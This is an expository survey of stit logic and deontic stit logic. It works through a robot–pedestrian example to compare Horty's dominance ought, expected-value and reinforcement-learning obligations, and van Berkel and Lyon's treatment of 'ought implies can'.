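Each cell of a group is the intersection of one cell from each member. At m1, the group {R, H} has four cells, each containing one history. [{R, H}]F*hit* is therefore true on h4, so R and H together see to the collision that neither sees to alone. Larger groups control more. The empty group controls nothing because its one cell contains all the histories through the moment, which makes [∅]φ equivalent to □φ.

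Under this notion of group action, a group can guarantee an outcome even if some of its members contribute nothing. On h2, R guarantees safety by braking, so {R, H} guarantees it as well, even though H has just stepped into the path R would have taken by swerving. Troquard acknowledges this and describes a stricter operator from Belnap, Perloff and Xu, on which a group sees to φ only if no smaller part of it could have ensured φ. By that standard, R and H jointly see to the collision on h4 but not to safety on h2. The stricter operator is better for assigning credit or blame, but the looser one is enough for working out what a team of robots can achieve.

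### The axioms

Ming Xu axiomatised the logic of □ and [i] without tenses. For agents 1 to n, the system adds the following to propositional logic:

- The S5 axioms for □.
- The S5 axioms for each [i].
- □φ → [i]φ: whatever is settled, every agent guarantees.
- (◇[1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]φₙ) → ◇([1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]φₙ): if each agent separately has the ability to guarantee something, then they can all do so at once.
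- Modus ponens, and from a proof of φ, infer □φ.

The operator [i] obeys S5 because an agent's cells partition the histories, just as S5's accessibility relation partitions worlds. Axiom T becomes [i]φ → φ, so if an agent sees to it that φ, then φ is true. The fourth item is the independence axiom. Xu proved that the system is decidable, and that it is sound and complete for the tree models. With three or more agents, adding an operator for every group of agents makes the system undecidable.

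The independence axiom implies that one agent can make another see to something only if it was already inevitable. Suppose that R sees to it that H sees to φ, so [R][H]φ is true at some m/h, and take any other history h′ through m. By independence, some history h″ lies both in R's present cell and in the cell of H that contains h′. Since h″ is in R's cell, [H]φ is true at m/h″, so φ is true throughout that cell of H and hence on h′. But h′ was arbitrary, so φ is true on every history through m and was already settled. For two agents, Troquard also proves the converse, that the independence axiom follows from [1][2]φ → □φ given the other axioms.

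### Doing without the tree

In a language without tenses, a formula evaluated at m1 never depends on what is true at any other moment, so one can discard the tree and keep only the grid. A *relational stit model* consists of a set of worlds and, for each agent, an equivalence relation that holds between two worlds if they belong to the same action of that agent. □φ is true if φ holds at every world, and [i]φ is true at a world w if φ holds at every world that agent i's relation links to w. Independence becomes the condition that, however one picks one equivalence class for each agent, the chosen classes share at least one world.

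Canavotto reports a theorem by Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber that a tenseless formula is true somewhere in a tree model exactly if it is true somewhere in a relational model. The histories through a single moment of a tree model can serve as the worlds of a relational model. Conversely, we can turn each world of a relational model into a history and let all the histories divide immediately after a single moment. The same tenseless formulas are therefore valid in both kinds of model, so a prover can work with relational models, which are simpler.

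Modellers using the small models must let the truth of basic sentences such as *safe* or *brake* vary from world to world, or agents would have nothing to bring about.

*Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* (Lorini 2013) restores the tenses by adding relations for earlier and later, for belonging to the same moment, and for the joint choice of all the agents. Lorini requires that if world v is in the future of world w, and u belongs to the same moment as v, then u is in the future of some world that the agents' joint choice at w does not separate from w. This condition prevents agents from choosing between histories that have not yet divided, and Lorini also needs it to prove that moments never branch backward. He gives a complete set of axioms for these models.

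### Stit and games

The grid is a game between a row player and a column player, without payoffs. Stit is slightly more general. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, notes that game theory usually requires the players' combined choices to fix a single outcome, whereas a box in a stit grid may hold several.

Marc Pauly developed *coalition logic* for reasoning about such games. Its formula [C]φ means "coalition C is able to guarantee φ at the next step". In stit this is ◇[C]Xφ, where X is the "next" operator of CTL*. Jan Broersen, Herzig and Troquard proved that the translation preserves validity if time is discrete and endless and the choices of all the agents together determine the next moment. The two notations are easy to confuse, because [C]φ in stit means that C is actually guaranteeing φ.

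*Alternating-time temporal logic*, or ATL, extends coalition logic from single moves to strategies. Suppose R can stop only by slowing down at one moment and braking at the next, and otherwise rolls on. At the first moment ◇[R]F*stopped* is false, because slowing down still allows histories on which R fails to brake. But R can guarantee stopping with the strategy of slowing down and then braking. Horty added strategies to stit, and Broersen, Herzig and Troquard showed that ATL can be translated into a version of stit with strategies.

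Coalition logic and ATL describe only what agents can do. They can express that R was able to guarantee safety at m1, but not that it did not do so on h3. Judging R's conduct as well as its abilities therefore requires the extra expressiveness of stit.

Stit and ATL can still share models. In *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, Boudou and Lorini (2018) interpret stit on the structures normally used for ATL, which consist of states, named actions and transitions that depend on all the agents' actions together. A history becomes an endless sequence of states and joint actions, and two sequences are equivalent for R if they begin in the same state and R makes the same first move in both. Boudou and Lorini prove that exactly the same formulas are satisfiable on these structures as on trees with discrete time, provided that a joint action may have more than one result. A modeller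 can therefore describe a robot as a transition system and still use stit to analyse what it sees to.

### When agents get in each other's way

Suppose two delivery robots reach a doorway wide enough for only one. Either can go through, but not both at once. Independence requires a history on which both do, so a model that gives each robot the action "go through" violates independence. Bentzen accepts independence but calls it "rather strong". Canavotto regards agents who interfere with one another as a real difficulty for stit.

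The usual remedy is to describe actions as things each agent controls by itself. If the actions are "drive at the doorway" and "wait", all four combinations are possible, and the robots jam if both drive. In this model, as in reality, neither robot can guarantee that it gets through by driving at the doorway. Independence applies only to choices made at the same moment, so a robot that parks in the doorway can leave the other with fewer options later.

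That answers the objection for many engineering purposes, but not for attributing responsibility. If an operator's override cancels R's braking in the same control tick, we would want to say that the operator prevented R from braking. But by the result about [R][H]φ, no agent can see to another's conduct at the same moment unless that conduct was settled anyway, so the modeller has to put the override at a later moment or treat R's action as only sending the command. Canavotto instead adds a relation of *opposing* between types of action, so that the logic can represent interference directly.

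### Results without types of action

A cell is one particular action at one moment. Nothing in the model marks R's braking today and its braking yesterday as the same type of action. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, observe that stit focuses on the result an agent brings about, not the action the agent performs, and they add action types to the models. Canavotto gives the example of a woman who breaks a glass. Stit can express that she saw to it that the glass broke, but not that she did so by dropping it, or that someone else did the same thing without breaking anything. This limitation matters for ethics because many duties concern types of action, such as lying.

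A simple partial remedy is to introduce a basic sentence *brake* that is true on exactly the histories where R brakes, so that *brake* → [R]*brake* holds. This is enough for a code with a short list of manoeuvres. But *brake* is only a sentence, so the logic does not force the modeller to apply it consistently from one moment to the next.

Defenders of plain stit also reject the complaint that it is a logic of action without actions. *Doing without action types* points out that Horty defines obligation by ranking the available actions, so the models contain actions even though the language has no names for them. The paper argues that action types are unnecessary even for explaining how an agent can do something knowingly. However, explicit types seem more natural for a duty such as "never lie", since someone has to specify what counts as lying in any case.

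### Seeing to tautologies

Because □φ → [i]φ is an axiom, R sees to it that it rains or does not rain. R also sees to everything that happens to be settled, including yesterday's weather. Most people would say R has nothing to do with either. Chellas accepted the consequence. According to Troquard, he argued that whoever sees to something also sees to whatever follows from it logically, and tautologies follow from everything.

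Belnap gives a counterexample to the principle that an agent who sees to something also sees to everything it implies. A nurse who bandages an injured man sees to the bandaging but not to the injury, although "an injured man is bandaged" implies "there is an injured man". Deliberative stit gives the right answer because it is already settled that the man is injured when the nurse acts. But it still has some odd consequences. If R deliberatively sees to *safe* and it rained yesterday, then R also deliberatively sees to "nobody will be hit and it rained yesterday", since that conjunction is not settled either.

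Since the two operators are interdefinable, a modeller can write proofs with [i], which obeys the simple rules of S5, and use deliberative stit to assign credit or blame. In a code of duties, a duty to see to a tautology does little harm, because R cannot fail to fulfil it.

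## Deriving what an agent ought to do from the value of outcomes

At m1, R can guarantee that nobody will be hit, but nothing in stit logic so far implies that it ought to. In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) derives such duties from the value of outcomes, developing a proposal he first published in 1996. The only addition the model needs is a *value function*, which assigns a real number to each history. In the street example, h1 to h4 are worth 8, 8, 10 and 0 in Case 1. Case 2 differs only in that h3 is worth 8.

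Horty leaves open what the numbers measure. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, repeat his list of candidates: the total utility of all agents, their average utility, or some aggregate that also depends on how utility is distributed. In every version, each history has a single number that is the same at every moment and for every agent.

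### From what ought to be to what R ought to do

A history through m is best if no other history through m has a higher value. "It ought to be that φ", written Oφ, is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every best history h′ through m. This is the ranked version of standard deontic logic, with histories in place of worlds. It assumes that best histories exist, which is always true when the number of histories is finite.

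The older analysis of duty, called the Meinong–Chisholm reduction, combines O with stit. It takes "i ought to see to it that φ" to mean "it ought to be that i sees to it that φ", or O[i]φ. This partly repairs SDL, because the formula now includes an agent. *Session 10* (2019), lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives the example of Albert, who has trained hard and ought to win a medal. "It ought to be that Albert wins" can be true while "it ought to be that Albert sees to it that he wins" is false, because winning is not in his power.

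Peter Geach objected to the reduction with an example of two dancers. Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred, so if it ought to be that one dances with the other, the reduction seems to give both of them the duty. Horty replied that "Fred sees to it that they dance" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance" are different sentences, even though the dance is the same. McNamara, in the review *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, finds the example awkward, because in stit logic Fred can guarantee a dance only if Ginger is unable to refuse. A better example is Case 1 of the street scenario, where the only best history is h3, in which H stays put and R swerves. H guarantees safety and R does not, so O[H]*safe* is true and O[R]*safe* is false, which means Geach's objection fails against the stit version of the reduction.

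### The gambling problem

Horty rejected the reduction for a different reason. Suppose an agent may pay $5 to bet on a coin toss. She gets $10 if she wins and nothing if she loses, and she keeps her $5 if she declines. The value of each history is the amount she ends up with. In the single best history she gambles and wins, so it ought to be that she gambles, and by the reduction she ought to gamble. Hardly anyone would accept that she has this duty. Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book, finds it doubly strange that the conclusion does not depend on the odds, since she would have the same duty even if the coin nearly always came up against her.

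Case 1 is the gambling problem with H in place of the coin. R swerves on h3, so O[R]*swerve* is true, and R supposedly ought to swerve toward a pedestrian who may step into its path. R does not guarantee safety on h3, so O¬[R]*safe* is also true, which means it ought to be that R does *not* guarantee that nobody will be hit.

In Case 2 the reduction requires too little. Nobody is hit on the best histories, h1, h2 and h3, so O*safe* is true. But O[R]*safe* is false, because on h3 R swerves, which leaves a collision possible. Under the reduction, then, R has no duty to keep H safe, even though swerving gains nothing and braking would remove the danger. Both cases go wrong because O depends only on the best histories, and not on the other histories that the same action leaves open.

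McNamara points out that the gambling argument depends on a disputed principle. In Horty's semantics, if φ ought to be and φ necessitates ψ, then ψ ought to be too. Winning requires gambling, so "it ought to be that she wins" implies "it ought to be that she gambles". Many logicians have questioned this principle because it causes paradoxes elsewhere in deontic logic. A defender of the reduction could reject it, but would then need a different account of "it ought to be", because the principle holds on any account that equates what ought to be with what is true in all the best histories. The gambling problem therefore remains decisive against the usual account.

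### Comparing actions state by state

Horty's alternative ranks actions instead of histories. The simplest way to do so would be to count braking as at least as good as swerving if every history in which R brakes is at least as good as every history in which R swerves. That works in Case 2, but it is too strict in general. Suppose H will stumble on the kerb if it steps aside, which is bad whatever R does, and that swerving never gains anything:

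| | H stays | H steps aside |
|---|---|---|
| **R brakes** | 8 | 5 |
| **R swerves** | 7 | 0 |

Braking can turn out worse (5) than swerving (7), so the simple comparison gives no result. But if H stays, braking is better by 8 to 7, and if H steps aside, it is better by 5 to 0. H will do one or the other, and R's choice does not affect which. Braking is therefore better. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning, and Horty builds it into the definition of duty:

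1. A *state* for agent i at m is the intersection of one choice cell from each of the other agents. R has two states at m1, {h1, h3} (H stays) and {h2, h4} (H steps aside).
2. For sets of histories X and Y, X ≤ Y if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in X and every h′ in Y.
3. An action K′ *weakly dominates* an action K if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S. It *dominates* K if, in addition, K does not weakly dominate K′.
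4. An action of agent i is *optimal* at m if no other action of i at m dominates it.
5. ⊙iφ, "agent i ought to see to it that φ", is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in every optimal action of i at m.

One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The last clause does not depend on h, so R has the same duties at m1 on all four histories, including those on which it breaks them.

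If an agent has finitely many actions, at least one is optimal. If it has infinitely many, there may be no optimal action, and clause 5 would then make everything a duty. Suppose R may drive at any speed below 30 km/h and faster is always better. Every speed is dominated by a higher one, so R has no optimal speed. Horty's general definition avoids this problem by making ⊙iφ true if, for each action K that does not guarantee φ, some action K′ dominates K and guarantees φ, and every action that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees φ. Under this definition, R ought to drive faster than 29 km/h.

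In Case 1, swerving is better if H stays (10 to 8), and braking is better if H steps aside (8 to 0). Neither dominates, so both are optimal, and R ought to see to something only if both actions guarantee it. Together the two actions contain all four histories, so R's only duties concern what is already settled. This removes the absurd duty to swerve, but R also has no duty to keep H safe. The gambler likewise has neither a duty to bet nor a duty to decline.

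In Case 2, the actions tie at 8 if H stays, and braking is better by 8 to 0 if H steps aside. Braking dominates and is the only optimal action. So ⊙R*brake* and ⊙R*safe* are both true, and R ought to see to it that nobody will be hit.

H's duties follow from the same definitions, with R's choices as the states. In both cases, H's choice makes no difference if R brakes, and staying is much better than stepping aside if R swerves. Staying therefore dominates, and ⊙H*safe* is true. This leads to the hard-to-accept conclusion that in Case 1 the pedestrian has a duty to keep everyone safe by standing still, while the robot driving at the pedestrian has no such duty.

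Neither kind of ought implies the other. In Case 2, R ought to brake, but it is not true that it ought to be that R brakes, because R swerves on one of the best histories. But when there are finitely many histories, ⊙Rφ rules out O¬φ. Every best history h belongs to some action K. If K is not optimal, some optimal action K′ dominates it, and in the state containing h, every history in K′ is at least as good as h and so is also best. At least one optimal action therefore contains a best history. If the optimal actions guarantee φ, then φ is true on that history, so O¬φ is false.

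The definitions also apply to groups, whose states come from the choices of everyone outside the group. At m1 there are no agents other than R and H, so in Case 1 the pair's only optimal joint action is the one leading to h3. As a pair, they ought to see to it that R swerves and H stays put. If R brakes and H stays put, each meets its individual obligations, but the pair violates its joint obligation.

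### Why so few duties survive

In Case 1, R loses its duty to brake if swerving is even slightly better when H stays. Suppose h3 is worth 8.001 and the collision −1000. If H stays, swerving is better by 0.001, so braking does not dominate it and ⊙R*safe* is false. Both actions are still optimal. A program that proved permissions from ⊙ would certify the swerve as permitted, since R has no duty not to swerve. The definition uses only the order of the values, so a tiny gain in one state counts as much as a disaster in the other.

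McNamara shows that ordinary positive duties disappear in the same way. Suppose someone has promised to be somewhere and can get there only by driving. At every intersection, another driver could run the light and kill her. Staying at home is better in that case, so driving does not dominate it, and on the dominance account she has no duty to keep the appointment. McNamara grants that people may have only dominance to go on when they have no idea what others will do, but they are rarely so ignorant and evidently rely on something more.

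A modeller can recover some of the missing duties by changing the values. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) describe a car that can stay in its lane behind a slower car or overtake and risk a head-on collision. They rank every history in which the car stays above every history in which it overtakes, because staying eliminates the risk. Similarly, braking dominates for R if h3 is worth less than 8 because R endangered H there. But the value of h3 then includes a judgement about R's action, so the modeller has already assumed the duty that the logic derives. This is reasonable when a traffic code has already settled that the manoeuvre is wrong, but it cannot help anyone decide whether it is wrong.

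Bartha later proposed a rule that keeps the original values and still uses no probabilities. Where neither action dominates the other, the agent ought to take the one whose worst outcome is better. In Case 1, braking is never worth less than 8, while swerving can be worth 0, so R ought to brake. This *maximin* rule gives a cautious answer here, but it would also require the driver to stay at home, since the worst outcome of driving is her death. R would have to brake even if it knew that H had only a one-in-a-billion chance of stepping aside.

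### Adding probabilities

Let q be the probability that H stays put. Braking has an expected value of 8q + 8(1 − q) = 8, and in Case 1 swerving has an expected value of 10q + 0(1 − q) = 10q. If R ought to do whatever has the highest expected value, it ought to swerve when q is above 0.8 and brake when q is below 0.8. At exactly 0.8 the two actions have equal expected value, so neither is required.

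With the collision valued at −1000, swerving is worth 10q − 1000(1 − q) = 1010q − 1000. This exceeds 8 only if q is greater than 1008/1010, or about 0.998. In general, suppose swerving gains g compared with braking if H stays and loses L if H steps aside. Then R ought to swerve if q > L/(g + L). The size of the loss now matters, which it did not under dominance. If the gain is a thousandth of a point and the collision is worth −1000, R ought to swerve only if the chance that H steps aside is less than about one in a million.

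In Case 2, swerving is worth 8q, so R ought to brake unless q is exactly 1. If q is 1, the two actions tie, and R no longer has the duty to brake that it has under dominance. This can happen only when some possible history has zero probability in the model. If every history has a positive probability and R's choice does not affect what H does, a dominated action never has the highest expected value, so every duty under dominance is also a duty under expected value, which adds further duties.

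| Rule | Case 1 | Case 1 with the collision at −1000 | Case 2 | What the modeller must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought-to-be, O[R] | swerve | swerve | no duty | an order of the histories from worst to best |
| Dominance, ⊙R | no duty | no duty | brake | that order, and the agents' independent choices |
| Maximin | brake | brake | brake | the same as for dominance |
| Expected value | swerve if q > 0.8, brake if q < 0.8 | swerve if q > 1008/1010, brake if q is lower | brake if q < 1 | probabilities, and numbers whose differences mean something |

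As McNamara reports, Horty avoided expected value because he thought the probabilities of outcomes are often unavailable or meaningless, especially where they depend on what other agents choose. This defence is weaker for a robot, because its manufacturer can record how often pedestrians step aside in front of its machines. But where the harm is grave, what the robot ought to do depends on very small probabilities. If a collision is valued at −1000, R's duty changes when H's chance of stepping aside passes one in 505. Estimating such a rate reliably would take thousands of observations of similar encounters, and no observation can show whether a collision should be valued at −1000 or −10,000.

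Bartha added probabilities cautiously, assigning them only to well-understood chance mechanisms such as coin tosses and dice. He first let these mechanisms form states alongside the choices of other agents. Horty's states come only from agents. Suppose that, in the table where H may stumble, H is replaced with a ball that may or may not roll aside by chance, and the numbers stay the same. R now has only one state, which contains all four histories. Braking can yield 5 and swerving can yield 7, so braking no longer dominates and R's duty disappears, merely because a ball is not an agent. The duty returns if the ball's movement also forms states.

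This remedy works only if the chance process is independent of R's action. If the road is icy and R can skid only by swerving, "R skids" and "R does not skid" do not divide the histories in which R brakes. Bartha handles such cases by using the chance of each outcome given the action and the state. He also allows for outcomes whose exact value is unknown. Suppose q is known to be 0.9, a safe swerve is worth at least 9.5, and a collision is worth at least 0. Swerving then has an expected value of at least 8.55, so it is better than braking whatever the exact values of those two outcomes are.

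Ramírez Abarca and Broersen instead take the probabilities from what the agent believes, so that what an agent ought to do by its own lights can contradict what it ought to do under dominance. Engineers usually take them from a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which gives the probability of each next state after each action and a reward for reaching it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, unroll such a process into a stit tree and define the quality of an action K at m as

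Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) × max Q(K′).

The sum runs over the moments m′ that can come next if the agent does K, and the maximum over the actions K′ available at m′. At the end of the tree, the calculation uses the values of the histories instead. The agent ought to see to whatever all its highest-quality actions guarantee. The highest-quality actions are exactly those that a perfect maximiser of long-run reward would choose.

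Because the formula uses a maximum, it evaluates each action as if the agent will choose well later. Suppose again that R can stop only by slowing down now and braking at the next moment, and that stopping is best. Slowing down then has the highest quality, so R ought to slow down. This holds even if R will in fact fail to brake, in which case slowing down may be pointless or worse. Ethicists disagree about whether an agent's foreseeable failures should change what it ought to do now. R does not yet have a duty to see to it that it stops, because slowing down does not guarantee that. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a *strategic* ought, which covers whatever every optimal strategy guarantees if the agent follows it throughout.

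In this logic, duties can include statements about probability, such as "the probability that nobody will be hit is at least 0.9". Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, admit that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from component failure rates. The definition also has a stranger consequence. If q is 0.95 in Case 1, R ought to swerve, and swerving makes the probability of safety exactly 0.95. R therefore ought to see to it that this probability is at least 0.9, but also that it is no more than 0.95. Dominance has the same defect, since both rules turn every guaranteed side effect of the optimal actions into a duty.

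### When others' choices depend on one's own

Sure-thing reasoning is safe only if the agent's action does not influence the state. *Session 10* shows this with one of Horty's examples, a student who can study or slack. Slacking is worth 6 if she passes and 2 if she fails, while studying is worth 4 and 0 respectively. Slacking is therefore better by 2 whether she passes or fails. But studying makes passing more likely. If the chance of passing is 0.8 with study and 0.1 without, studying has an expected value of 3.2 and slacking 2.4.

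Horty's definition avoids this mistake because only simultaneous choices by other agents are states, and passing is not one. If a pedestrian sees R swerve and then jumps aside, the jump is not a state either, because it comes too late. In that case, q must be the probability that H stays *if R swerves*.

Independence rules out influence between agents' choices but not correlation. Two robots that run the same program on the same sensor readings will make the same move, yet a stit model must include histories on which they differ, and dominance counts those histories like any others. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In it, a very reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. Dominance favours one action, while expected value, calculated from the predictor's accuracy, favours the other. Philosophers disagree about which to follow.

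### Whose values, and values of what

Bartha objects mainly that Horty's framework uses a single value function for all agents. The gambling problem itself seems to need more than one. Winning $10 is best for the gambler, but the bookmaker loses whatever the gambler wins, so if both count equally, all the outcomes are equally good. Bartha accepts that a different example would restore the problem, such as deciding whether to allow research that might bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. Still, he would let the ranking of histories vary from agent to agent, because otherwise the model cannot represent conflicts between one agent's interest and the common good.

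In their 2020 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that all the agents share a goal. This suits the traffic rules they study, which every car is supposed to follow to avoid collisions. It is less suitable for the street example, because the 2 points that h3 has over braking in Case 1 may simply represent the time that R's owner saves, and H has no obvious reason to count them.

The later work separates a machine's task from its duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point in every other location, so the policy with the highest reward takes the shortest route. The designers also want the drone to avoid a playground, where a spill would be especially harmful. Adjusting the rewards to make it do so would hide the trade-off, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state the duty as a formula and look for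 the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy it. Makarova and Abbas describe the result as two value functions, an explicit one for the mission and an implicit one underlying the duty.

The same separation changes what the robot ought to do. If the 2 points in Case 1 belong to R's mission and not to its ethics, the ethical values of the four histories are 8, 8, 8 and 0, as in Case 2, where dominance gives R a duty to keep H safe without any probabilities. If R is an ambulance and getting past H may save a patient, the gain belongs in the ethical values, and dominance again yields no duty. Even after the modeller removes the mission from the value function, someone still has to justify the remaining numbers. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) traces the use of such numbers to the utilitarian roots of Horty's approach, and other versions of deontic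 stit logic do without them.

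## Obligation without numbers, and what "ought implies can" commits one to

Someone who thinks that R's duties come from traffic law or from H's rights has no obvious way to choose the numbers in a value function. Partly for this reason, van Berkel and Lyon (2019) avoid such numbers in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*. They use relational stit models, in which worlds serve as histories, and mark some worlds as ideal for each agent. The *relational ought* ⊗iφ is true at a world if φ is true at every world that is ideal for agent i from that world.

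In the street example, a modeller might mark h1 and h2, the histories where R brakes, as ideal for R. ⊗R*brake* and ⊗R*safe* are then both true, even in Case 1, where R had neither duty under dominance. But the modeller supplied this verdict by choosing which histories to mark. The marks let us reason from duties, whatever their source, but don't explain why R has them.

### Conditions on the ideal worlds

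The strength of the logic depends on which conditions the marks must meet. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, written by the same two logicians for the deontic logic conference DEON 2020, sets out these conditions. In the table, w ≈ v means that w and v belong to the same moment, w ≈i v means that they belong to the same action of agent i, and w ▷i v means that v is ideal for agent i from w.

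| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | ≈ is an equivalence relation | The worlds fall into separate moments. |
| C2 | ≈i is an equivalence relation, and w ≈i v implies w ≈ v | Each agent's actions divide up the worlds of a moment. |
| C3 | if u₁, …, uₙ share a moment, some v has u₁ ≈1 v, …, uₙ ≈n v | Any combination of the agents' actions is possible. |
| D1 | w ≈ v and w ▷i u imply v ▷i u | The same worlds are ideal from everywhere in a moment. |
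| D2 | for every w, some v has w ▷i v | There is always an ideal world. |
| D3 | w ▷i v implies w ≈ v | Ideal worlds belong to the present moment. |
| D4 | w ▷i v and v ≈i u imply w ▷i u | If one world of an action is ideal, they all are. |
| D5 | for every w, some v has w ▷i v, and v ≈i u implies w ▷i u for every u | Some action consists entirely of ideal worlds. |

C1 to C3 are the usual stit conditions. D1, which every logic in the paper includes, makes R's duties the same whatever R is about to do. The other four are optional. D3 fails if R is late with a delivery and the only ideal worlds are those in which R set out on time, since R can no longer reach them.

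D4 fails if the modeller takes the best histories of Case 2, h1, h2 and h3, as ideal for R, because h4 belongs to the same action as h3 and is not ideal. ⊗R*safe* is then true and ⊗R[R]*safe* is false. The same gap made the Meinong–Chisholm reduction demand too little. D5 still holds, because both worlds in which R brakes are ideal. If D4 holds, ⊗iφ and ⊗i[i]φ are equivalent, so R ought to see to whatever ought to be the case for R.

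Horty's dominance ought satisfies all of these conditions if each agent has finitely many actions. The ideal worlds for an agent are those in its optimal actions. At least one action is optimal (D2), every optimal action is available now (D3) and counts as optimal as a whole (D4, and hence D5), and the same actions are optimal whichever history the agent is on (D1).

### Do the theorems need the numbers?

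A value function adds no theorems. Van Berkel and Lyon prove that exactly the same formulas are valid in models with a value function and the dominance ought as in models with ideal worlds that meet D1 to D4. The result also covers models in which an agent has infinitely many actions and none is optimal.

The harder half of the proof turns marks into numbers. One assignment that meets its requirements gives 1 to every world that is ideal for all the agents and 0 to every other world. Suppose braking is ideal for R and staying put is ideal for H. Then h1 gets 1 and the rest get 0. If H stays put, braking gets 1 and swerving gets 0. If H steps aside, both get 0, so braking dominates swerving. Staying put dominates stepping aside for H in the same way. These numbers do not measure welfare, since the collision and the harmless swerve both get 0.

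To that extent, the theorems do not depend on a utilitarian reading, and someone who bases duties on rights can accept all of them. The objection that Horty's logic presupposes utilitarianism therefore fails against the theorems, although it may still succeed against a particular duty derived from particular numbers.

The result has two limits. The language can express only the duties of single agents, so it does not cover the joint duty of R and H to produce h3 in Case 1. The result also relies on numbers attached to worlds, which allows the same course of events to have different values at different moments, whereas Horty gives each history one permanent value. This difference does not matter in a language without tenses. Yuko Murakami had already shown that the tenseless logic has the same theorems whether the values are only 0 and 1 or any natural numbers.

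With tenses, the choice of values can matter. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, proves that giving each whole history a fixed value of 0 or 1 makes additional formulas valid. Once all the histories still possible have the same value, no action is better than any other, and the agents can never again have a duty they could break. Whether the original theorems are exactly right for whole histories valued by natural numbers was still open.

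### Ten meanings of "can"

With D3 and D5, the logic proves ⊗iφ → ◇[i]φ, which means that if an agent ought to see to something, the agent has an action that guarantees it. This is one version of the principle "ought implies can". Philosophers usually credit the principle to Kant, though a Roman legal maxim already held that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. They disagree about what "can" means, and *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* distinguishes ten readings.

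| Ought implies … | Formula: ⊗iφ implies | Philosophers associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | ¬⊗i¬φ | Alan Ross Anderson and Omar Khayyam Moore, von Wright |
| actual possibility | ◇φ | J. A. van Eck |
| ability | ◇[i]φ | Horty, von Wright |
| violability | ◇¬φ | Anderson and Moore, Norman Dahl |
| refrainability | ◇[i]¬[i]φ | Alvin Goldman |
| opportunity | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | David Copp, von Wright |
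| ability and opportunity | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | Peter Vranas, von Wright |
| control | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | Michael Stocker |
| "ought to be possible" | ⊗i◇φ | Jaakko Hintikka |
| "ought to be able" | ⊗i◇[i]φ | Jaakko Hintikka |

Not everyone named in the last column clearly endorses the formula beside their name. Von Wright discussed several readings in different works, and seems to have favoured ability and opportunity, as Vranas does. Hintikka held only that it *ought* to be the case that duties are possible to fulfil. The last two formulas adapt that idea to single duties.

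The differences matter in the street. The next table assumes that the ideal worlds for R are all at m1.

| Supposed duty of R at m1 | Readings that rule it out |
|---|---|
| that nobody will be hit (⊗R*safe*) | control |
| that H stays put (⊗R*stay*) | ability; ability and opportunity; control; "ought to be able" |
| that there is or is not a collision | violability; refrainability; opportunity; ability and opportunity; control |

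R can guarantee that nobody is hit, so on the ability reading it can have a duty to keep H safe. On the control reading it cannot have that duty, because H may stay put, and so R cannot guarantee that someone is hit. A duty to ensure that H stays put resembles the paper's example of a duty to bring about a lunar eclipse, because in both cases the event is possible but the agent has no way to produce it.

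Refrainability does not rule out this duty because its formula uses [i]. R never guarantees that H stays put, so R trivially guarantees that R does not guarantee it. For the same reason, refrainability is equivalent to violability in this logic. Replacing [i] in the formula with deliberative stit, as in the earlier definition of refraining, makes it equivalent to ability and opportunity, and R's supposed duty disappears.

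"Ability and opportunity" gives the most sensible results of the ten. It allows the duty to keep H safe and excludes the other two.

### Duties that nobody can break

The relational ought does not satisfy that reading as it stands. A tautology is true at every ideal world, so everyone always has a duty to bring about every tautology. Under D3, everyone also has a duty to bring about whatever is already settled. Von Wright thought that a command to open a window or keep it closed demands nothing. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo likewise argue that a duty is meaningful only if it can be violated, since an unbreakable duty gives no reason to act one way rather than another.

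Adding violability as an axiom does not help, because it makes the logic inconsistent. The duty to bring about a tautology is provable, and the axiom would turn it into the possibility of a contradiction. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* therefore defines two *deliberative* oughts:

- The *weak deliberative ought* is ⊗iφ ∧ ◇¬φ. The agent ought to see to φ, and φ may turn out false.
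- The *strong deliberative ought* is ⊗iφ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ. The agent ought to see to φ, and it has an action that guarantees the opposite.

Neither a weak nor a strong deliberative duty applies to a tautology. If braking is ideal for R, then R has a weak deliberative duty to keep H safe, because a collision is possible, but not a strong one, because R cannot guarantee a collision. R does have a strong deliberative duty to brake, because it can swerve and so guarantee that it does not brake.

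The paper replaces ⊗i with the strong ought in control, and with the weak ought in violability, refrainability, opportunity, and "ability and opportunity". All five are then provable in suitable logics, but violability becomes true by definition, so it can't settle any dispute. In the 2023 thesis, van Berkel calls the definitions ad hoc and replaces the ideal worlds with a list of sets of worlds for each agent and moment. φ is a duty if the set of worlds where φ is true is on the list. A modeller can leave the set of all worlds off the list, so tautologies need not be duties, and each of the ten readings can serve as an axiom without causing a contradiction.

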